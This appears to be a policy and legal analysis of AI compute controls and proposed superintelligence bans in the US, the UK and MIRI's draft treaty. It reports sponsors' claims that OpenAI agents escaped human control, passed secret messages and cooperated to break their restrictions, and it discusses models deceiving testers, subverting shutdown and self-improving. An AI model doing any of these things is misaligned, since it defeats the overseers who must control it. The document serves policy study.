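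The drafters anticipated some ways around this number. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, extended the control to models trained abroad in facilities that used restricted American chips, and to fine-tuned (further trained for a particular task) or compressed versions of those models. Data-centre operators with a special authorisation could fine-tune a controlled model for foreign customers, but only if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. Without this limit, an operator could have described a major new training run as fine-tuning.

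Authorised operators could also let customers use a controlled model over the internet. But if an interface could release data fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public, and the conditions for authorised data centres stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication". A developer might therefore have found it easier to publish a model than to send it privately to one customer abroad, as might also happen under China's October 2026 draft, which uses the same figure of 10^26.

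Such an exemption is consistent with American export law, which generally does not restrict published information. It also protects open research, and a licence requirement is of little use once anyone can download a model.

Technology companies and allied governments objected to the wider rule, mainly over its worldwide chip limits. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Because nobody had to comply with the weights control, there is no record of how developers would have avoided it.

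### Counting redesigned and smuggled chips

Estimates of the scale of lawful redesign are fairly reliable because Nvidia reports its sales. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, although the licence requirement took effect before the quarter ended. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about one million H20s in 2024.

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher because smugglers don't report their sales. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Individual cases confirm that the trade exists but not how large it is. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million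 of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

Smuggling may have given China nearly as much processing power in 2024 as lawful sales of the H20 did, even though far fewer chips were smuggled. Smugglers have no reason to carry the weaker versions. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, their combined total processing performance would be about 2.2 billion, compared with about 2.4 billion for the million H20s. The low estimate of 10,000 smuggled chips would reduce their total to about 7 per cent of the H20 total, and the highest estimates would put it well above the H20 total.

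BIS can restrict the H20 by changing a number, as it did with the A800. But the smuggled H100s were already far above the threshold, so only better enforcement can stop the smuggling.

### Did the limits fail?

Critics can point to the A800 and H800, which complied with the 2022 rule but kept all the processing performance of the original chips. Chinese developers bought them legally for about a year, and DeepSeek used H800s to train a model that impressed the industry. CSIS concluded in 2025 that China's AI companies remained competitive despite the controls. Critics can therefore argue that the limits reduced American firms' sales and led Chinese engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

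Defenders reply that the controls were meant to slow Chinese developers and did so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Introl cites data suggesting that the controls widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, but its forecast suggests that computing power is still scarce.

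The two readings partly concern different versions of the rule. The 2022 version failed to keep powerful training chips out of China because Nvidia could comply by changing a feature that mattered less than processing performance. To comply with the 2023 version, Nvidia had to sell a chip with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so the redesign gave the government much of what it wanted, at least for training. DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence against the 2023 version, since its developers had bought their chips before that version took effect.

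Nobody can measure what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips, and Washington has allowed sales of stronger chips since 2025, which makes the effect of the limits even harder to isolate. No chip threshold can prevent developers from finding better training methods, which weaken any fixed limit over time. A developer that halves the operations needed to train an equally capable model gains as much as one that doubles its supply of chips.

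## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States. The bill would prohibit systems mainly for what they can do. It also sets a threshold for training operations, but only to determine which systems a temporary pause covers and which companies need official permission afterwards.

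The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two definitions, six traits and a pause

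The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill bans anyone from building or deploying either kind.

A second ban covers systems that meet neither definition but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. This kind of precursor is a trait of the AI system itself, whereas a chemical precursor is a substance that inspectors can weigh and lock up.

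The bill lists six of these traits, and a system needs to display only one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the traits also include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors first announced the bill, they also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability to ban.

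Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for use inside their own company. The ban on possession could cover a university that keeps a copy of a published model to study it, and the ban on funding could cover an investor who never touches the software.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which its official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft list and in the abandoned American control on model weights. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving the department's jobs unfilled.

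After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, a kind of permit, from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Whether the department granted any charters would depend on the safety standard it set. New Zealand created an approval process for recreational drugs but never approved any.

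*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the law and compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, it proposes the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. These penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause.

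The word "circumvent" could make some workarounds crimes. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations has stayed under the compute limit, but a prosecutor might argue that it stopped there to circumvent the pause. Under the Analogue Act, intent to avoid drug laws can help prove what a product was for, but it is not itself an offence.

The clauses use several of the techniques found in drug law and export control:

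| Clause | Technique | What somebody would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| First definition | Effect (a capability test) | Does the system beat people in most domains? |
| Second definition | Effect | Could the system carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity? |
| Precursor ban | A list of effects, which "could lead to" may extend | Does the system display one of the traits? |
| Pause | Threshold | Did training use at least 10^25 operations? |
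| Charter | Threshold, with official approval | Has the department approved the company and the system? |

None of these tests depends on what the developer wants the system for. A model built to design vaccines is not exempt if it can also automate AI research. The Chemical Weapons Convention does take purpose into account, so it allows a waterworks to use chlorine despite the chemical's toxicity.

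### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The sponsors narrowed their main definition between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The first summary covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the version introduced, a system must exceed human performance in most domains to meet the definition.

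Removing "match" excludes systems that are only as good as people, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have used Brockman's remark as evidence that OpenAI had released a banned system under the first wording, but the remark would be much weaker evidence under the second.

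"Most" is also narrower than "a broad range", which could mean thirty domains out of a hundred. But someone still has to list the domains and decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert in each.

News accounts of the definition in the bill as introduced leave out the words about easy modification. If the bill no longer contains those words, developers can be much more certain about whether a model is legal. Under the earlier wording, a model could be illegal on the day of its release because of what someone else might later do with it, such as giving it more tools or further training. Without that wording, however, a company might sell a system with some of its abilities switched off and leave customers to switch them on.

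The second definition also changed. In the summary, it covered systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The introduced version adds the destruction of humanity, and accounts of it do not mention the government. "Undermining" is vague and might have covered a system good at political propaganda, so leaving it out would make the ban easier to defend.

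These changes matter less than they seem to, because the precursor ban covers systems that fall far below either definition.

### "Could lead to", "automate" and "greatly accelerate"

American courts do not require criminal statutes to be exact, and a word of degree does not by itself make a law void. Courts have mostly upheld "substantially similar" in the Analogue Act, and in *Boyce Motor Lines* the Supreme Court upheld a rule that drivers carrying dangerous goods must avoid crowded streets and tunnels "so far as practicable".

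"Could lead to" is the bill's most doubtful phrase. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court struck down the clause about "a serious potential risk" of injury because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and then guess how dangerous it was. The justices did not object to laws under which a jury judges how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. But a jury applying "could lead to" would have to imagine how a present-day trait might lead to a machine that nobody has built. The phrase also sets no minimum probability, so it could cover better memory or faster arithmetic.

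The scope of the ban depends on whether a court reads the list of six traits as complete or as a set of examples. If the list is complete, "could lead to" merely explains why those traits are on it, and the prosecution has to prove only that a system displays one of them. If the six are examples, prosecutors could propose a seventh at trial, and the developer would not learn that the trait was illegal until the jury agreed. Judges who wanted to uphold the statute would probably treat the list as complete.

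Courts might also narrow the ban by asking what people ordinarily call the thing, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons statute in *Bond*. But ordinary usage may not help developers much. BIS already applies the term "super intelligence" to chips on general sale. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

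It is unclear how much of the research process a system must automate to fall under the ban. The ban is fairly narrow if the system must automate the whole process, from choosing an experiment to training the next model, but it could cover a program that tests code overnight if automating any step is enough. A vagueness challenge to the word "automate" would probably fail, because courts routinely choose between two possible meanings of a statute. A developer might still persuade a judge to adopt the narrow meaning, since courts sometimes resolve a real doubt in favour of the accused.

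"Greatly accelerate" has the same weakness as "substantially similar", because nobody knows how much is enough. It also lacks a baseline, whereas chemists comparing two drugs have both molecules to examine. Acceleration could be measured against research done without any AI, with last year's tools or at a rival company, and each comparison would give a different answer.

Since courts usually judge vagueness on the facts of the case, a company whose own records showed research running ten times faster would have little hope of arguing that the phrase was too vague. A company whose research ran 30 per cent faster would have a much better argument, but few companies would want to test it in court when the penalty for losing is 20 years in prison.

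Arbitrary enforcement may be a bigger problem than lack of fair notice. If many existing systems have a listed trait, every company, university and hobbyist with a copy would be breaking the law, and prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge. The Supreme Court warned against such laws in 1876. Judges could not strike the bill down merely for being broad, but they would have reason to examine it closely if its limits were also uncertain.

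### What recklessness adds

The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge that *McFadden* requires for drug analogues, and much easier than the wilfulness required to convict an exporter.

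Suppose a company's early tests suggest that its new model sometimes deceives the people testing it. The company cancels the remaining tests and starts using the model. If the law required knowledge, the company could say that it never established whether the model was deceptive. Under a recklessness standard, the early results might be enough to convict. Legislators have good reason to prefer that standard, because punishing only developers who knew would give developers a reason to avoid testing.

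A recklessness standard still protects a developer who had no warning. A company whose careful tests found nothing would not be guilty merely because someone later discovered that its model could hack into computers, at least for the period before the discovery.

A knowledge requirement does much less to fix vague wording. A developer can know exactly what its model does and still not know whether the effect counts as "greatly" accelerating research. *Vagueness as Impossibility* raises this objection to mental elements in general. A court could instead require recklessness about whether the law applied, but that might make things worse for the accused, because the less clear a statute is, the easier it is to show that a company knew it might be violating it. A cautious lawyer's memo saying that a model "might qualify" could become the prosecution's main evidence.

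The word "unjustifiable" requires another judgement. A company could argue that a small risk was worth taking for a model that might find new medicines, and jurors would have to weigh that risk against the possible benefit. A charter system gives that decision to officials with scientific advisers, before anyone builds the model.

The ban on possession also complicates testing, because a company that finds a listed trait in its model already possesses a banned system and can no longer claim not to know. According to the sponsors' September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies would probably be reluctant to ask for that help unless prompt reporting protected them from prosecution.

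### Does the bill ban models already in use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would ban existing AI models, relying mainly on the sponsors' own words. In a September press release announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, so if the sponsors are right about the technology, the leading companies' current models would be illegal.

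The sponsors' earlier press release further supports Schlangen's argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It adds that people have used AI to create new viruses, and treats this as a sign that AI could help develop biological weapons. On the sponsors' account, AI systems have already shown abilities that correspond to three of the six traits.

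A press release is not evidence of what a particular model can do, and judges give such statements little weight when they interpret a statute. The phrase "can automate research" may have been a striking way to describe tools that help researchers. But once a law's drafters have publicly said that current models have the banned traits, a developer of those models could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

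Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. If METR is right, AI had made progress more than 50 per cent faster than in the earlier period, when researchers were already using some AI.

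Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. That is right about the wording, but the estimate does not settle either question for a court. It describes the combined effect of a company's tools and staff over a period of time, whereas the bill bans individual systems for their own capacities, so a prosecutor would have to show what one particular model contributed.

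The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems. A model that can write convincing lies for a novel's villain has some capacity to deceive, and so does one that can bluff at poker. The requirement that a system "display" the trait might exclude models that could deceive people but don't, but a single recorded lie during testing might satisfy it.

Schlangen's conclusion seems right for the most capable models, at least on the natural reading of the first trait. It also reveals a conflict within the bill. The charter system is meant to let companies keep building advanced AI with the department's approval, but if every advanced system has a banned trait, the department can lawfully approve almost nothing.

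### A ban that is meant to be broad

The sponsors would probably not regard the coverage of current models as a mistake. Casar highlighted the precursor ban to reporters when introducing the bill, and had earlier called on Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

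The sponsors' main example is an incident involving OpenAI that came to light in July. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, over 1,000 of the company's AI agents worked out by themselves how to reach the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and cooperated to break the restrictions on them. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. If systems already behave like this, a ban covering only future systems would come too late to address the danger the sponsors describe.

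The sponsors also present the bill as holding companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if the technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Casar added that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

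Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

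The argument for banning precursors is a serious one. A ban on superintelligence alone would apply only once somebody had built one, and by then the authorities might not be able to enforce it. A law meant to prevent superintelligence from being built has to cover systems that are not yet superintelligent, and it will inevitably catch some that would never have become so. Supporters can reasonably say that losing some useful products is acceptable if the alternative is a catastrophe.

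That argument justifies strict control of today's strongest systems better than it justifies this particular crime. The pause already stops new development above 10^25 operations, and a developer can check that number before starting. The precursor ban mainly adds systems that already exist and systems that become dangerous with less training. The latter are a good reason not to rely on the number alone, since any fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. Legislators could cover both kinds of system without leaving developers unsure which ones could lead to a prison sentence.

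Even some allies want a different law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and describes AI as a race with China.

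### Testing the models, or stopping the buildings

Other bills before the same Congress would restrict developers less or would not criminalize superintelligence. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is among the mildest. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The news site Common Dreams contrasts these voluntary guidelines with the compulsory system that Sanders and Casar want.

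Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. Like S. 5493, it defines superintelligence and sets a threshold (here 10^26 training operations), but it uses them for evaluation. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Hawley introduced it, and it has made no recorded progress since.

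A vague definition does less damage in a law that requires testing than in a ban. If officials wrongly decide that a model might be close to superintelligence, its developer has to run unnecessary tests, whereas the same mistake under S. 5493 could put the developer on trial. The tests might also produce the evidence that a later ban would need, such as which dangerous abilities tend to appear together and how reliably anyone can measure them. However, the sponsors of S. 5493 want to stop companies from building dangerous models, which an evaluation programme alone does not do.

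Sanders had tried a third approach before the superintelligence bill. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would ban an input, so nobody would have to measure what an AI system can do. An inspector could see whether a company is building a data centre, and the company would know before construction starts whether the law applies.

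That clarity makes the moratorium less accurate. It would block a data centre meant for harmless services along with one meant for training dangerous models, while developers could keep training in the centres they already have. It is also much less clear when the moratorium would end than when it would begin. Almost any AI law protects the public from something, so companies would argue that the first modest statute had lifted the moratorium, and its supporters would disagree.

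### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

By November Casar was looking for a bill that might pass. A day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" for the next Congress, and that some Republicans might support it.

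When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. But according to Reason, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition. The bill's first precursor trait comes closest to defining it. A narrower bill that borrowed that trait's wording would leave out the new department and the other traits, but it would still leave unclear what "automate" covers and how much acceleration counts as great.

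People already use AI in research in very different ways. At one company, a researcher might ask a model to check some code. At another, the model might suggest fifty experiments and let the researcher choose one. At a third, it might run the experiments, change its successor's design and start training the successor with nobody supervising. Only the third use is clearly recursive self-improvement, but all three companies may be using the same model, so "the capacity to automate" research could describe it in every case.

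A ban on the activity would avoid this difficulty. Congress could, for example, prohibit companies from letting an AI system start training a successor unless a named employee had approved the run. A company would know in advance whether it was complying, and investigators could check its records afterwards. The company could also keep using the same model to check code.

A company could get around such a rule by having one employee sign approvals for hundreds of runs a day without reading the proposals. Legislators could require "meaningful" approval, but a jury would then have to decide how carefully someone must read a proposal before the approval counts.

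## The UK superintelligence bill and MIRI's draft treaty

A British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would ban superintelligence and make it a crime to let AI systems carry out AI research unless a person approves each important stage in advance. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026.

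Ten months earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, had published a draft treaty with the same aim. Both drafts combine a broad ban on superintelligence with narrower rules about things officials can observe. MIRI's draft sets numerical limits for developers, whereas ControlAI's leaves any such limits to ministers.

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

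ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's report on Sobel's bill, quotes almost identical wording.

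Unlike the American bill, this definition does not compare the system with people, so it needs no list of domains in which the system must outperform them. A court would have to decide what the system could do to the state. Testers can't release the system against the real police to find out, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and expert opinion.

The definition may also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A model that is good only at hacking might qualify if it could disable police computers during a riot, because "circumvent" requires much less than defeating the police. The system also does not have to act on its own, so the definition could include a tool that a criminal gang directs.

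Sobel also worked with ControlAI on a "kill switch" amendment to a separate bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" excludes the gang's tool, and the "and" suggests that a system must be able to do all three. But "upend international stability" is vaguer than anything in the superintelligence bill's definition.

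Vague wording does less harm in an emergency power than in a criminal offence, although a shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks that use the same data centre. If Parliament passed both texts, British law would have two definitions of superintelligence, and some systems would meet only one.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

In the American bill, a precursor is a trait of an AI system. ControlAI uses the word for three different things:

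- A precursor resource is a measurable input to AI development. The draft requires ministers to list computing capacity.
- A precursor skill is an ability of the system itself. The draft names four: attacking computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
- A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names automated AI research.

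The UK bill sets no limit on how much computing power a developer may use. It lets the minister designate major suppliers of computing power, who must record who their customers are, how much each one gets and, if they know, what it is for. Every supplier must report a customer if it knows or suspects the customer is using its computers to commit an offence under the bill. The minister must publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion, much like the "red flags" in American export control.

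A system has a listed skill only if it can use that skill "independently", meaning that any human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or otherwise falls short of real control. A model that plans and runs a cyberattack while somebody clicks "approve" therefore counts, but one that helps a human hacker does not. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data, to prevent a "material" improvement in these skills.

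An improvement is material if somebody with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase. Ministers may set test scores as evidence of this, but not as conclusive evidence. Experts could easily disagree, as chemists did over whether XLR-11 resembled a listed drug. Developers could at least follow published precautions, and the minister would have to review the reasoning behind them every six months.

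The ban on automated research covers an activity, so it does not outlaw a model merely because somebody could use it for such research. It applies when an AI system sets or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of AI research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could let a model propose experiments for a researcher to choose from, but could not let it redesign and train its successor unsupervised.

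However, the phrase "nominal or perfunctory" appears only in the rule on skills. Approvals signed without reading might therefore satisfy the rule on accelerants.

### Life sentences for facilitating superintelligence

Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who intentionally does work designed to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

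Facilitating superintelligence includes work designed to materially improve a listed skill. An engineer who builds a much better autonomous hacking system could therefore face a life sentence, even if the system is far from superintelligent. Good intentions are not a defence, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts permitted purposes.

The draft also punishes recklessness, which it defines more broadly than American criminal law usually does. A developer is reckless if its work created a substantial risk and the developer "failed to give due consideration" to that risk when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have done so, which means someone who never noticed the risk could be guilty. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work is connected with a material improvement in a listed skill.

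Suppose a company trains a better programming model and then finds that the model has also become much better at breaking into networks. The presumption would count against the company, though it could still show that it had weighed the risk sensibly. It might also be protected if it reported the result, because the draft requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme within six months. Accounts of the American bill mention no such scheme.

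The Home Secretary could add to all three lists. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve a new skill, while a new resource would take effect unless Parliament objected. The draft seems intended to require approval for new accelerants too, but the relevant clause mistakenly refers to itself instead of the power it is meant to limit. Read literally, it would let a minister create an offence punishable by life imprisonment unless Parliament objected. Judges can correct obvious drafting errors, but legislators should fix this one before it reaches a court.

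### The bill's progress and the objection about other countries

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills without government support usually have little chance of becoming law (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

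The bill's next debate was due on 13 November but probably did not take place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

The government also opposes a kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought one country could not make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers.

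The same objection applies to the bill, which does not cover work done wholly abroad. A British company could lawfully move its research to another country, provided it did not direct the work from Britain. ControlAI answers this with a clause that obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban. Burnham has since called for a much looser commitment, an agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

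### MIRI's ban and its three training limits

MIRI's researchers have drafted a detailed treaty to ban superintelligence worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the treaty and other countries join later. Article I forbids member states to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and requires them to stop anyone else from doing so on their territory.

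The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a system for that, and the drafters say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would have preferred to limit capability, but chose to limit the number of computing operations used in training because inspectors can count them.

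| Training | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| More than 10^22 | A report in advance, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| More than 10^23, if it is further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A new Coalition Technical Body would administer these rules. It could pause a run that produced worrying results, or allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

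The treaty treats anyone who breaks the limits without permission as aiming to create superintelligence, so prosecutors and inspectors would not have to prove what a secret training run was for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets the holder of a suspicious stock explain it.

The draft treaty also prevents one dispute over how to count operations. A developer might argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one, so the treaty uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

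The limit of 10^24 is low by the standards of current AI, and a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would begin. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. About 30 had exceeded 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a guide to the treaty from May 2026. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

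Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so estimates for the newest ones are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has continued since GPT-4, the largest training runs now exceed 10^27 operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

### Sixteen chips for a week, or for two years

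Training limits are hard to enforce if anyone can collect chips in secret. The treaty therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The American rule on overseas data centres starts at nearly fifty times as much computing power.

The drafters chose 16 because of how long such a cluster would take to reach each training limit. Their figures give the following calculation:

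- One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many, 1,980 trillion, on 8-bit numbers.
- Sixteen of them perform about 31,700 trillion a second at full speed.
- Real training might achieve half of that, or roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.
- Dividing 10^22 by that speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The same cluster would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared but lawful cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would probably not wait two years to train a prohibited model.

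The cluster limit would be less effective at enforcing the limit on further training. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit, 10^23 operations, in about 73 days. Developers have already released the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 operations, so somebody could download one and illegally train it past the limit without using enough chips to require inspection.

A developer might also try to get around the cluster limit by keeping 15 chips in each of several buildings. The treaty counts chips together if fast connections link them or if they work together on the same task, and it forbids splitting up clusters to avoid the rule. But the drafters think that while intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, they might find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

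### How training limits lose force

A fixed limit on training operations permits stronger models as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially needed 10^24 operations.

| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
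|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

By the fifth year, a developer could train a model as capable as the ones originally prohibited without even having to report it. If the operations needed fell tenfold each year, this would take only two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold.

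The limit may already be less effective. The drafters set it slightly below the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 with 2025 methods. If methods improved at Ho's rate for one more year, a developer could match that model with about 10^24 operations.

Officials could lower the limits, but to offset four years of progress they would have to reduce the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the new limit would cover some home PCs. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it would be wrong to try.

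Distillation, in which developers train a new model on a stronger model's answers, could weaken the limits further. It can give a small model some of the stronger model's abilities with much less training. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the operations the stronger model uses to write its answers would arguably not count. Inspectors could refuse the technique above 10^22 operations, but developers would not need their permission below that level.

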